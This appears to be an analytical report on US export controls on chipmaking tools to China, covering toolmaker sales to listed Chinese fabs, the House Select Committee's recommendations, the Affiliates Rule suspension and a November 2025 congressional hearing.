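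Some of the foreign increase would have happened even if ASML and Tokyo Electron had changed nothing. The time-of-sale measure counts sales to YMTC only after BIS listed it in December 2022, so a toolmaker that sold YMTC the same amount every year would show a sudden jump in sales to restricted entities. As a share of the two companies' China revenue, sales to already restricted buyers grew by 50%, much less than the tripling.

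Most of ASML's $2.98 billion in sales did not displace sales by American companies, because none of them competes seriously with it in lithography. The complaint that US rules put American companies at a disadvantage therefore rests mainly on Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion in sales. ASML's sales are more relevant to whether the restrictions keep equipment from the buyers they target.

These dollar comparisons depend partly on the exchange rates the committee chose. It converted ASML's and Tokyo Electron's figures at fixed rates of $1.14 to the euro and $0.0071 to the yen. Using the same rates for every year keeps currency swings out of the growth figures. If the euro were worth 5% less, ASML's sales in dollars would be about $150 million lower, which is far too little to change the ranking.

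Applied Materials' data are a bigger problem, because the American total of $786 million includes them. Applied counted sales made to listed companies before they were listed, which inflates its figure, and left out affiliates, which lowers it. The committee disclosed both differences but did not estimate their size. However, Lam alone accounts for more than half of the $786 million, and its sales to already restricted buyers certainly fell in 2024.

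Footnote 86 contradicts the main text on the American companies' sales to restricted entities. According to the text, their sales to entities restricted at the time of sale fell by 56%. According to the footnote, sales on that measure held roughly steady, growing 16% in two years, while sales on the February 2025 measure fell. The committee's staff most likely swapped the two labels in the footnote. Swapping them back makes the footnote agree with the text and also fits Lam, whose sales on the February 2025 measure more than doubled in one year. If the labels are correct, the central contrast between American and foreign companies is much weaker. The committee's published figures suggest that the labels were swapped but aren't enough to confirm it.

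Through March and April 2025, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted entities ran slightly below their 2024 level, but still above that of 2022. BIS had just listed several of their top customers, though neither company generally had to stop selling to them. The committee suggested that the companies might be pausing to adjust, might have pushed deliveries to later in the year, or might have begun a lasting reduction in these sales. The comparison is unreliable because the committee estimated full-year sales from only a few months, and toolmakers' deliveries are uneven.

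### Lam's new customers

Lam's sales figures were the committee's best evidence that Chinese companies were getting around the lists. From fiscal 2022 to early 2025, close to 4% of Lam's worldwide revenue came from entities that were already restricted when they bought, compared with about 2% for Applied and 1% for KLA. Lam's share peaked at 7.5% in fiscal 2023, then dropped to around 3% the next year.

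In dollars, that drop was about $900 million. Over the same year, Lam's sales on the February 2025 measure rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. A company that was already restricted in 2023 or 2024 would normally still have been restricted in February 2025, so the larger figure contains the smaller one. Subtracting one from the other leaves Lam's sales to companies that the government had not yet listed but soon would. The committee published enough percentages to fill in the rest:

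| Lam's sales in China (approximate) | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers already restricted | $1.3 billion (29%) | $0.4 billion (7%) |
| Buyers restricted later, by February 2025 | $0.4 billion (10%) | $3.3 billion (52%) |
| All other buyers | $2.7 billion (61%) | $2.6 billion (41%) |
| Total | $4.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Lam's sales to companies that would soon be listed rose by almost $3 billion, more than the $2 billion the committee cited. Those sales grew from a tenth of Lam's business in China to over half, while sales to buyers that stayed off the lists barely changed.

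The committee suggested that Lam "may have" shifted sales from restricted customers to substitutes. The timing is consistent with this, as is the ownership that SwaySure and Pengxinxu share with PXW, which was already listed. Anyone trying to evade the rules would have good reason to set up new companies that were not on any list.

The totals still don't show that a particular order moved from one buyer to another. To show that, the committee would have needed to match the customers Lam lost with the ones it gained, by product and date, and it published no such match. PXW and SwaySure, the most obvious pair, don't fit well. PXW was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron but not of any American toolmaker, so it can't have been one of the big accounts Lam gave up. Lam's large restricted customers were more likely SMIC, which mainly makes logic chips, and YMTC, which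 makes flash memory. SwaySure was reportedly developing memory for AI, a different product from either.

The February 2025 measure is also shaped by hindsight, because BIS chose which companies to list in December 2024 after lawmakers had complained that those companies were filling their fabs with American tools. Companies picked partly because they had been buying a lot will naturally show a surge in purchases before the listing. New fabs also buy most of their equipment in a short burst, whatever is happening to older customers elsewhere.

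Already restricted entities accounted for 24.6% of Tokyo Electron's China revenue in 2023 and 21.3% in 2024, while the share on the February 2025 measure rose from 47.2% to 51.3%. Lam's sales shifted in the same way, but Tokyo Electron mostly did not need American permission to sell to restricted buyers, so some of the growth at the new fabs must have had causes other than US licensing. Lam's swing was about five times larger, and the greater pressure on an American company to avoid listed customers would help explain the difference.

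Whether or not Lam's sales amounted to substitution, they show a weakness in entity-based controls. Lam could sell about $3.3 billion of equipment and services in one year to companies that the government would soon decide were too dangerous to supply freely, and listing those companies afterward did not recover the machines they had already bought.

### ASML's older machines

China's share of ASML's lithography sales doubled in two years. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated it by the number of machines, dividing the company's confidential China figures by the worldwide totals in its annual report:

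| China's share of ASML lithography machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Dry machines print through air instead of water and make older types of chips. ASML sold 418 lithography machines in 2024, and nearly 250 of them went to China. Those machines made up a smaller share of revenue (36%) than of units sold, because other countries could buy EUV machines, which cost several times as much.

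After Dutch controls restricted sales of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i in late 2023, Chinese orders for both models fell to zero in 2024. Orders for the NXT:1980i, which fabs making older chips could still buy freely, nearly tripled that year.

In its press release, the committee wrote that China appeared to be stockpiling lithography equipment just below the level at which restrictions begin. It may well have been, but a fab that could no longer buy the NXT:2050i it wanted would also order the next best machine, and China was building a great deal of 28 nm capacity. Sales data don't show whether a fab needs a machine for 28 nm production or is holding it for something more advanced. The committee wrote only that buyers "could be" diverting these machines, and it gave no example.

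A 70% Chinese share of ASML's immersion machines could mean that Chinese fabs were buying more or that everyone else was buying fewer. According to the toolmakers, both were happening. The near-tripling of NXT:1980i orders is stronger evidence of Chinese demand because it doesn't depend on what other countries bought.

### The licenses for SMIC

The committee's last finding concerned the government's own decisions. Two unnamed toolmakers supplied records of how BIS had handled their applications to supply SMIC under the lenient licensing policy of December 2020:

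| Applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates | One toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Another toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 56% of the first company's applications and 59% of the second's. Those rates understate its leniency because they include applications on which it never ruled. It approved 83% of the applications it decided for one company and 89% for the other.

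The counts don't show what SMIC received, because the committee had no information on which items the licenses covered. It thought they very likely weren't for advanced tools and may have been for older ones, in which case BIS was applying the policy as written. One application can also cover a spare part or a whole production line, and the second company usually named several SMIC affiliates in the same application. The committee didn't break the approvals down by year either, so the counts don't show whether BIS became stricter after October 2022 or after Huawei's 7 nm phone chip appeared in 2023.

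The committee blamed entity-based controls for failing to stop China's progress, but SMIC's listing was never a full ban. Part of the problem was the licensing policy, and a country-wide control with an equally generous policy would have let the same machines through.

### What the controls had achieved

The committee thought the existing rules had partly worked. Chinese capacity for advanced logic chips, most of it at SMIC, had grown only slightly since the 2020 listing and the 2022 controls. Chinese companies held a low single-digit percentage of the world market for such chips and a mid-to-high single-digit percentage for memory. China's share kept rising in older logic chips, which are made with tools that were mostly unrestricted.

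Huawei's Ascend AI processors were the committee's main example of the limits on advanced production. US officials estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of them in 2025. Press reports implied output equivalent to 250,000 of its best model, the 910C, and one industry analysis put the number of 910Cs at 800,000. That analysis attributed the high figure partly to stockpiled parts and projected that production would drop to around 300,000 in 2026 if high-bandwidth memory stayed scarce.

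By comparison, the committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States in 2025. Many of these would be Nvidia processors with two to four times the performance of a 910C. The upper figure is generous because it relies on a gain in 4-bit arithmetic, while the committee rated the other chips on more precise 16-bit calculations. Even the highest estimate for Huawei leaves it far behind, but estimates of its output differ fourfold, which shows how little outsiders know about what Chinese fabs produce.

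Tool sales alone don't explain the gap. Chinese fabs spent $38 billion on tools in 2024 and still made few advanced chips, which suggests that the country-wide bans on EUV and other leading-edge equipment had worked. It also suggests that most of the money went into older production, as the toolmakers maintained. In the committee's view, the same spending gave China a reserve of node-agnostic machines that it could later use to make advanced chips. The committee's figures fit either interpretation, because it had no data on where the machines were running or what they were making.

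### China's share of sales after 2024

If leftover orders had swollen the 2024 figures, China's share should have fallen once the toolmakers delivered them. At ASML, China's share of revenue did fall, to 24% in the first quarter of 2025 from 36% the year before. The company's chief executive had expected China to provide a bit over 25% of system sales that year. A shrinking backlog could explain the drop, but so could tighter export rules or fabs that had already stocked up.

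In November 2025, Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, told investors that several changes to trade rules over the past year had shrunk the part of the Chinese market that the company could serve. China's share of systems and services revenue had fallen to 28% in fiscal 2025 and to 25% in the final quarter, according to a transcript from MarketBeat (2025). China's share of total revenue that quarter was 29%, down from a peak of 45% in the first quarter of fiscal 2024, Asianet Newsable reported. Because the two measures differ by four points for the same quarter, the 28% for fiscal 2025 isn't directly comparable with the committee's 36% for fiscal 2024.

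China provided 28% of Applied Materials' revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, down from 35% a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Materials Q3 2026* (2026). Applied's total quarterly revenue rose 25% over the same period, to a record $9.12 billion, as chipmakers ordered more equipment for memory, leading-edge logic and advanced packaging (Applied Materials, 2026). Its revenue from China was therefore almost unchanged, at about $2.6 billion in each of the two quarters.

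## The report's recommendations and the dispute over country-wide bans

The House Select Committee on the CCP ended its October 2025 report with nine recommendations. The first six were for BIS and other parts of the executive branch, which could mostly act under powers they already had. The last three were mainly for Congress. The committee wanted them to:

1. bring allied export controls, above all Dutch and Japanese ones, fully into line with American controls;
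2. greatly expand the country-wide controls on tools, components and consumables for China;
3. put more Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List, and stop allied companies from selling tools to any restricted entity;
4. keep buyers from diverting the tools that China may still import, through inspections, location tracking and automatic restrictions on affiliates;
5. bar any fab in the world that uses American or allied tools from also using Chinese ones;
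6. restrict exports of the components that Chinese toolmakers need;
7. give BIS more money, staff and freedom in hiring;
8. pay whistleblowers who report export violations;
9. support American and allied toolmakers, mainly by training workers and attracting talent.

### What the wider controls would cover

The committee wanted to extend the country-wide list to anything a fab could use to make advanced or foundational chips, with a presumption of denial for license applications.

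The broadest proposal was to control every tool that can handle 300 mm (12-inch) wafers, the largest silicon discs in use. Fabs use them for all advanced and foundational chips, and widely for chips at around 90 nm and below. The existing list defines tools by technical parameters, so a toolmaker can try to design a capable machine that falls just outside them. Because a machine either takes a 300 mm wafer or doesn't, the committee thought this control would be "virtually impossible to design around".

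The committee acknowledged in a footnote that the country-wide control would affect a significant part of China's legacy chip output, and suggested that toolmakers might keep servicing existing legacy lines that posed no major security risk. In its summary, the committee wrote that country-wide controls "should include" all 300 mm tools, but in the detailed recommendation it wrote only that they "should potentially include" them.

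Foreign companies' fabs in China would need the same tools, and the committee did not propose exempting these fabs. 고 (2026) wrote in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, an article in a South Korean business outlet, that the MATCH Act would probably burden Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. Some analysts nonetheless thought the two companies could benefit, because Chinese memory makers would upgrade and expand more slowly.

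The committee proposed one exception to the 300 mm control, under which BIS should grant a license if a Chinese company already makes a substantial quantity of a comparable tool. The likely reason is that blocking such a sale would mostly just give it to the Chinese maker. But the committee did not define "substantial" or "comparable". According to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Chinese companies now supply 40% of their home market for etching and thin-film deposition tools. If BIS read the exception broadly, Lam, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron could keep selling many of their main products. Very few tools would qualify, however, if BIS decided that an etcher good enough for 28 nm chips is not comparable with one for 7 nm.

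The committee also asked for country-wide control of everything under 3B993 and 3B994. BIS restricts these node-agnostic tools, which include ASML's NXT:1980i, only for particular fabs. The 300 mm control would cover many of them but not all, so the committee wanted both controls. BIS had decided only ten months earlier that the same tools did not warrant a country-wide license requirement.

The committee wanted to raise the threshold for automatically adding logic chipmakers to the Entity List from 16/14 nm to 45 nm. It argued that military systems rely critically on chips in this range, and that American and allied forces should not come to depend on China for them. The new threshold is slightly above the 40 nm limit of the committee's own foundational category, so BIS would also have to list some producers of what the committee called legacy chips. The committee also wanted BIS to list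 CXMT.

The limits on components were aimed at China's own toolmakers. Equipment companies often buy half or more of their components from outside vendors, and sometimes only one vendor can supply what they need. ASML has told investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if it lost Carl Zeiss SMT, the German company that makes all its lenses and mirrors. The committee wanted BIS to ask the industry which components mattered most, confidentially if necessary, and to update the restrictions every year.

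American restrictions on components have been less effective than they could be because other countries sell similar components. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, described the problem to a House subcommittee in November 2025. McGuire (2025) writes in *Protecting the Foundation* that Japan and the United States are the two largest suppliers of these components, and that toolmakers often design machines to accept competing vendors' versions. BIS had put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, but allied governments had placed no comparable limits on sales to them.

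The committee preferred to persuade the allies through diplomacy, and suggested offering them lower tariffs and joint investment. If the allies refused, it wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). McGuire endorsed all nine recommendations but wanted to apply pressure first. He proposed suspending the exemptions for all 33 countries immediately and restoring each country's exemption once its controls matched the American ones.

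He cited a fall in American toolmakers' sales to restricted fabs after December 2024 as evidence that extraterritorial rules work. But the committee had reported that fall for ASML and Tokyo Electron, not American companies. The new rules mostly exempted those two firms, so the fall is weak evidence of how well the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) works.

### The case for covering the whole country

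Enforcing an entity-based control requires knowing who a buyer really is and what it will do with a machine. The committee argued that China can always act before enforcers find out. BIS has to notice a new company, work out what it is doing and persuade other departments to list it, and by then the company may have equipped its fab. Just before the report came out, BIS had extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by a listed one. This covers a listed company's subsidiaries, but not its sister companies if their shared owner isn't listed. The committee added that Chinese companies can help each other evade controls without corporate links.

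McGuire gave Congress a table of apparent cases but did not source each one. He wrote that some Huawei-affiliated fabs stood across the street from listed ones, and that SMIC described several new sites as 28 nm projects while pushing well below that level. He also wrote that a company called GTX existed specifically to get around the restrictions on its listed parent, a research center in Shanghai. According to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, industry sources similarly told CSIS that SiEn and Huawei's own fab in Dongguan had both been able to legally buy the etching, deposition and inspection tools they needed.

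A country-wide control bars all new machines of a given type from China, so exporters mainly need to know which country a machine is going to, and nobody has to check which fab uses it. Smugglers could still send machines through a third country, and the committee wanted BIS to pursue sellers who deliberately ignore the use of middlemen.

The EUV ban is the best precedent for a country-wide ban, because China still lacks a proven way to make the densest chips economically without those machines. But CSIS cited reports that a secure laboratory in Shenzhen had built an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines obtained on the secondary market. A country-wide ban doesn't control everything that a manufacturer has sold elsewhere.

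The committee also argued that banning only some tools could help Chinese toolmakers improve. If the United States and its allies banned only one kind of etcher, a Chinese fab could replace it with a Chinese etcher and run that alongside good foreign machines. The fab would keep producing chips while its engineers told the etcher's maker what to fix. Once the etcher was good enough, the fab could do the same with its deposition tools, and so on through the line "one-by-one".

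If every kind of foreign tool became unavailable at once, a company building a new fab would have no working production line to put a Chinese etcher in. Chinese toolmakers would have to solve every problem at the same time, with fewer customers to learn from. The committee therefore also wanted to exclude Chinese machines from fabs in other countries, which would stop the toolmakers from finding those customers abroad.

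The reasoning is strongest for new fabs and for lithography, because even an excellent etcher is useless in a production line that can't print a pattern. McGuire estimated that a fab using only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a level the industry reached in 2004. But China already has many fabs full of foreign machines, and Chinese toolmakers can keep learning in those fabs as long as they run.

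### Rival suppliers and a captive market

SEMI, the toolmakers' trade body, says governments should tailor export controls narrowly to specific security concerns and apply them jointly with other countries. It opposes unilateral American controls when buyers can get equivalent products elsewhere. An older SEMI letter, reported by eeNews Europe, listed competitive foreign alternatives to nearly all the American tools and materials it covered. Lam losing its place at YMTC to Tokyo Electron is the kind of case SEMI is concerned about.

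The committee's plan to bind the allies would address much of this objection to acting alone. But the allies would then share the cost, and their companies have protested. Zeiss warned that the MATCH Act would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of a Politico story by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

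Even if every ally joined a country-wide ban, Chinese toolmakers would still have their home market largely to themselves. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes Chinese fabs "designing out" American equipment because they no longer trust American companies to keep supplying it. The lost revenue would have paid for research, so on this view the controls weaken American toolmakers while strengthening their competitors.

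Another CSIS analysis, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, disputes that the controls caused China's push to replace foreign tools. That push was already official policy before April 2018, when the United States began the current era of controls by restricting chip sales to the telecommunications company ZTE. The committee agreed, and also doubted that Chinese toolmakers could absorb much more state money.

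Critics can accept that history. CSIS wrote that Beijing had spent decades pressing companies to buy Chinese products, with disappointing results because foreign ones were better. The controls gave buyers their own reason to switch to Chinese suppliers. Subsidies can pay for a toolmaker's factory, but the toolmaker also needs fabs willing to run its machines.

### Advanced chips under the existing controls

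In 2019 China's best logic production was two generations behind the industry's leaders. By late 2025 it was three behind, according to McGuire, and China could not make chips more advanced than 7 nm at scale. SMIC has improved since. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart a 2026-era Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC's newest process packs transistors about as densely as the N6 process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Without EUV, SMIC needs much more multipatterning to reach that density, so its process costs more and is less mature.

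Estimates of China's advanced capacity disagree widely. SemiAnalysis published a forecast for SMIC in September 2025. The market researcher TrendForce (2026) relayed figures from Nikkei's sources, and Tom's Hardware an estimate from the bank UBS:

| Estimate | What it covers | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
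| Nikkei, via TrendForce | China, 7 nm and possibly 5 nm class | under 20,000, with a goal of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | China, 28/22 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 |

These figures can't all be right, since SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC's most advanced lines alone is about as high as UBS's estimate for the whole country, which includes older 28 nm lines. Nikkei's figure of 100,000 is a goal, and TrendForce doubted that China could reach it under the tool controls. But SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's capacity to grow by more than three-quarters in two years. If that is right, the existing controls have kept Chinese fabs behind without stopping them from expanding, which is what the committee complained about.

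Huawei's output of AI chips has also grown. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's total. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300, so its total computing power would be roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The most generous analysis in the committee's report had expected Huawei's output to drop in 2026 if memory stayed scarce. The two estimates involve different chip models, but the newer one shows no sign of a drop.

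Somala and Bye expected Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls keep SMIC from buying the lithography machines it needs. The Council on Foreign Relations also judged that Huawei would fall short, even if it made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027.

Huawei appears to be limited more by supply than by demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company brought forward part of its chip roadmap in September 2026 but admitted that it could not keep up with demand. *华为43%，寒武11%*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), describes 15 Chinese AI chip companies competing for SMIC's advanced capacity, of which Huawei took 43%. Effective tool controls would produce a shortage like this, but low yields and scarce memory also contribute to it.

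### Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market

The evidence for faster substitution is also substantial. CSIS put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 10–15% before the controls tightened, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the government's 30% target. The committee's figures, which ended in 2023, are lower and not fully consistent with these, but they were also rising.

State funding and official pressure to buy Chinese equipment rose over the same years, so the controls don't fully explain Chinese toolmakers' gains. CSIS thought most of those gains were probably in equipment for older chips. One Chinese company, Naura, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28 nm production. Many Chinese fabs could still buy foreign machines for making older chips, which suggests they switched because they feared a future ban or because officials told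 them to.

That supports the critics' account of the motive. It also makes the effect of an actual ban harder to predict, because buyers who expect to lose their foreign suppliers have already begun to adjust. But foreign companies still held about two-thirds of the Chinese market in 2025, and a ban would open much of that share to Chinese toolmakers at once.

### Revenue and research after earlier controls

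The industry's early warnings about revenue did not come true while the AI boom kept lifting sales to new records (Fortune, 2025). By February 2025, the controls seemed to be starting to hurt, and Applied Materials reported a 25% drop in revenue from China.

Applied's results for the summer of 2026 are better evidence of how a country-wide ban would affect the toolmakers than the record years, when they were selling more to China than ever. Applied's total revenue reached a record that summer although its sales to China were flat. Strong demand for AI chips made that possible, and a ban that took effect during a slump could affect the toolmakers very differently.

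In 2022 the heads of ASML and KLA predicted that customers shut out of China would build their fabs elsewhere. That is plausible for fabs that serve world demand, but less so for fabs that the Chinese state finances to reduce its dependence on imports. Most of the toolmakers' Chinese revenue came from state-owned companies. If a ban stopped some state-financed fabs, companies elsewhere might not build the same capacity.

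There is little direct evidence about research spending. The committee did not ask the toolmakers for their research budgets in its letters, and the best-known figures come from a model. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), by ITIF, a think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum, estimates that if the American chip industry lost all its sales to China, American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research by 24%, or $14 billion. South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain $62 billion of those sales, and mainland Chinese companies $9 billion.

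The model covers the whole chip industry, whereas the three American toolmakers sold a little over $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024. At the same ratio of research to sales, losing all of those sales would cut their research spending by roughly $3.6 billion a year. This crude estimate assumes that they find no other buyers. If the allies joined the ban, American companies would still lose the sales, though not to their Japanese and Dutch rivals. The committee's plan for supporting the toolmakers consisted mostly of training and recruitment, which would not replace a loss of that size.

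### Would advanced production "grind to a halt"?

The committee predicted that without the equipment the five toolmakers sell to China each year, Chinese production of advanced chips "would grind to a halt", while production of foundational chips would merely stop growing. It did not explain why the effect on advanced chips would be so much greater.

A ban on sales leaves a fab with the machines it already has. McGuire, who supported the ban, expected the 300 mm control to stop advanced capacity from growing. He thought China might keep its existing 7 nm production for the foreseeable future unless the allies also restricted servicing.

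China's chip production could even keep growing for a while after imports of the machines end. By McGuire's count, China bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines in 2024, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The committee had itself warned that China was building up a reserve of such machines. Fabs could also move some of the machines they use for 28 nm chips to 7 nm production, though they would then make fewer older chips.

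AI chips might be even less exposed. SemiAnalysis calculated that 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month would be enough for millions of dies, the pieces of silicon in Huawei's Ascend processors. It estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would be more than twice that by the end of 2025, and expected memory to limit output instead. If those figures are right, freezing logic capacity would not reduce Huawei's output, and restrictions on tools for making memory would matter more. The competition for SMIC's capacity in 2026 suggests that SemiAnalysis was too optimistic about supply, but not that production would stop.

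A halt is more likely if the toolmakers also withdraw their engineers and spare parts, as the committee wanted. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, doubts that even this would cause a halt, citing local engineers, unofficial parts suppliers, and Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level needed for advanced chips. Lithography is the exception, because Chinese advanced chipmaking might not recover for some years if ASML's machines stopped working. Yet the committee suggested that BIS could license servicing for some lithography machines, the equipment China would find hardest to replace.

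## Hearings, letters and enforcement between the report and the bill

In November 2025, a month after the Select Committee published its report, the Trump administration suspended a new rule that did part of what the committee had asked for. A House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking tools later that month, and its leaders and other members wrote to the administration in February 2026. Days later, Applied Materials admitted shipping machines to SMIC without the licenses it needed.

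### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025. It automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed entities held a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or through other firms. The rule therefore covered a fab owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, even if officials did not know the fab existed.

BIS no longer had to list each new subsidiary by name, because sellers had to find out who owned their customers. A seller that knew of a listed owner but couldn't determine the size of the stake had to get a license, according to International Trade Insights (2025), a trade-law site.

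BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from November 10, after it had been in force for six weeks. The suspension followed President Trump's trade talks with Xi Jinping in South Korea, after which China also suspended the restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets that it had issued on October 9, according to the law firm Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10*. China was also to issue general licenses for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

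According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), exporters would file 245 fewer license applications because of the suspension. That is a small number for a rule that applied to every industry, but it excludes any sales that companies would have dropped rather than apply for a license.

The suspension reopened part of the gap that the Select Committee had criticized when it described Lam's sales to buyers that would soon be listed. The suspended rule might not have covered the best-known of those buyers, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, because they were sister companies of a listed firm, not its subsidiaries.

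The rule mattered more for subsidiaries. McGuire told Congress that SMIC had new, unlisted fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, and that YMTC used a network of subsidiaries to obtain restricted equipment. While the rule was in force, an American toolmaker needed a license to sell an etcher to any fab that was at least half-owned by a listed company. During the suspension, it needs one only if BIS has listed the fab itself or another control applies, such as the one on advanced production. The rule never applied to CXMT's fabs through their parent, because BIS had not listed the parent.

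BIS can also privately send a toolmaker a letter requiring a license for sales to an unlisted buyer. According to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, it had done so by late April 2026 for at least one plant of Hua Hong, a large Chinese chipmaker not under trade sanctions. Such a letter binds only the companies that receive it, and FDD could not tell whether other American toolmakers had received one.

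The Affiliates Rule was due to return automatically in November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. China also suspended its own measures, including export controls on 16 American entities, for two more months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. In early December 2026 the rule was still suspended, and its return depended partly on trade talks that had little to do with chipmaking tools.

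### The November hearing

Ten days after the suspension began, the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on South and Central Asia held a hearing on "export control loopholes" for chipmaking tools and their components. McGuire testified alongside Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer and former BIS assistant secretary.

All three saw problems with the existing system but disagreed about what they were. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, called the American controls on American companies sound and blamed the failure to get allies to match them. He described the result as the "worst of both worlds", because American companies lost sales and China got similar machines anyway. McGuire, who endorsed the Select Committee's country-wide controls, thought the American rules themselves were also too narrow.

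Ball overstated how much the existing rules blocked. He testified that US controls "largely" forbade exports of American etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement tools to Chinese firms, but the three American toolmakers had sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024. His description fits only the advanced and listed fabs. He also said that ASML's NXT:1980i machines were either stockpiled or diverted to advanced lines once they reached China. The Select Committee had not gone that far, and he gave no example.

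Ball gave more useful evidence on components, saying that American and allied companies could still sell China some parts, even for EUV machines. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Ball had helped draft, had already called for new measures to address such gaps in the controls. McGuire proposed applying the footnote 5 foreign direct product rule to every Chinese toolmaker, which would also stop allied vendors from supplying them.

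The two also differed on how to treat the allies. Ball wanted to give diplomacy a little more time and use the foreign direct product rule if it failed. McGuire wanted to apply pressure first, which he compared to how the United States had built the export-control coalition against Russia in 2022.

Ball warned that a country with a large share of the production of older, or "legacy", chips could use it as leverage, as China had with rare earths, but he left it to lawmakers to decide whether to prevent that. McGuire went further and wanted to slow China's growth in these chips. He cited a projection that its share of world production would rise from 34% in 2023 to 47% in 2027, and said that almost 60% of the legacy-chip fabs that started production between 2023 and 2025 were in China.

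Wolf was more cautious. He urged lawmakers to define loopholes precisely and weigh the harm to American industry, according to Citizen Portal's *Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary of the hearing. He said the government should impose a control if national security warranted it, and "if not, then not". Under a strict version of that test, the government would have to show a security risk before imposing a control to hold back China's toolmakers or limit its share of the legacy market.

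According to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025), Wolf also attributed staffing gaps at BIS to federal restructuring and layoffs. He wanted the bureau to hire more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience. Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, worried about a "talent drain". A shortage of investigators is a bigger problem for entity-based controls than for country-wide ones.

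The subcommittee's leaders blamed different presidents. In *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2025), the Michigan Republican accused the Biden administration of giving key allies a "free pass" and said he believed Trump was committed to closing the loopholes. Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, the senior Democrat, said Trump had turned export controls from a security tool into a bargaining chip. She warned that other countries might now see new restrictions as a return to the trade war, Medill on the Hill reported. Her complaint fits the Affiliates Rule well, since BIS had just suspended it after a trade deal.

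### The letter to Rubio and Lutnick

Kamlager-Dove nonetheless joined Huizenga in asking for new restrictions. On February 9, 2026, they and six other House members wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who had demanded tougher controls as a senator in 2023, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks, Chairman Mast Lead Letter* (2026) names the other signatories:

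- Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, and Gregory Meeks, its senior Democrat, who led the letter;
- John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee;
- Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, and Greg Stanton and Johnny Olszewski, both Democrats.

They asked the administration to press allies for country-wide controls on "chokepoint" tools and components, meaning those China cannot produce itself. This appears narrower than the Select Committee's proposal to control every tool for 300 mm wafers. Like the exception in that proposal, the request does not specify how good a Chinese machine must be before China counts as able to produce that tool.

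The lawmakers argued for country-wide controls mainly on the grounds that American officials can't readily check what happens to a machine in China. Chinese authorities must approve an inspection, which can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors. The lawmakers also cited a Financial Times report that China was upgrading imported tools, probably beyond the level at which export controls apply. A machine that was legal to sell could therefore exceed the limit later.

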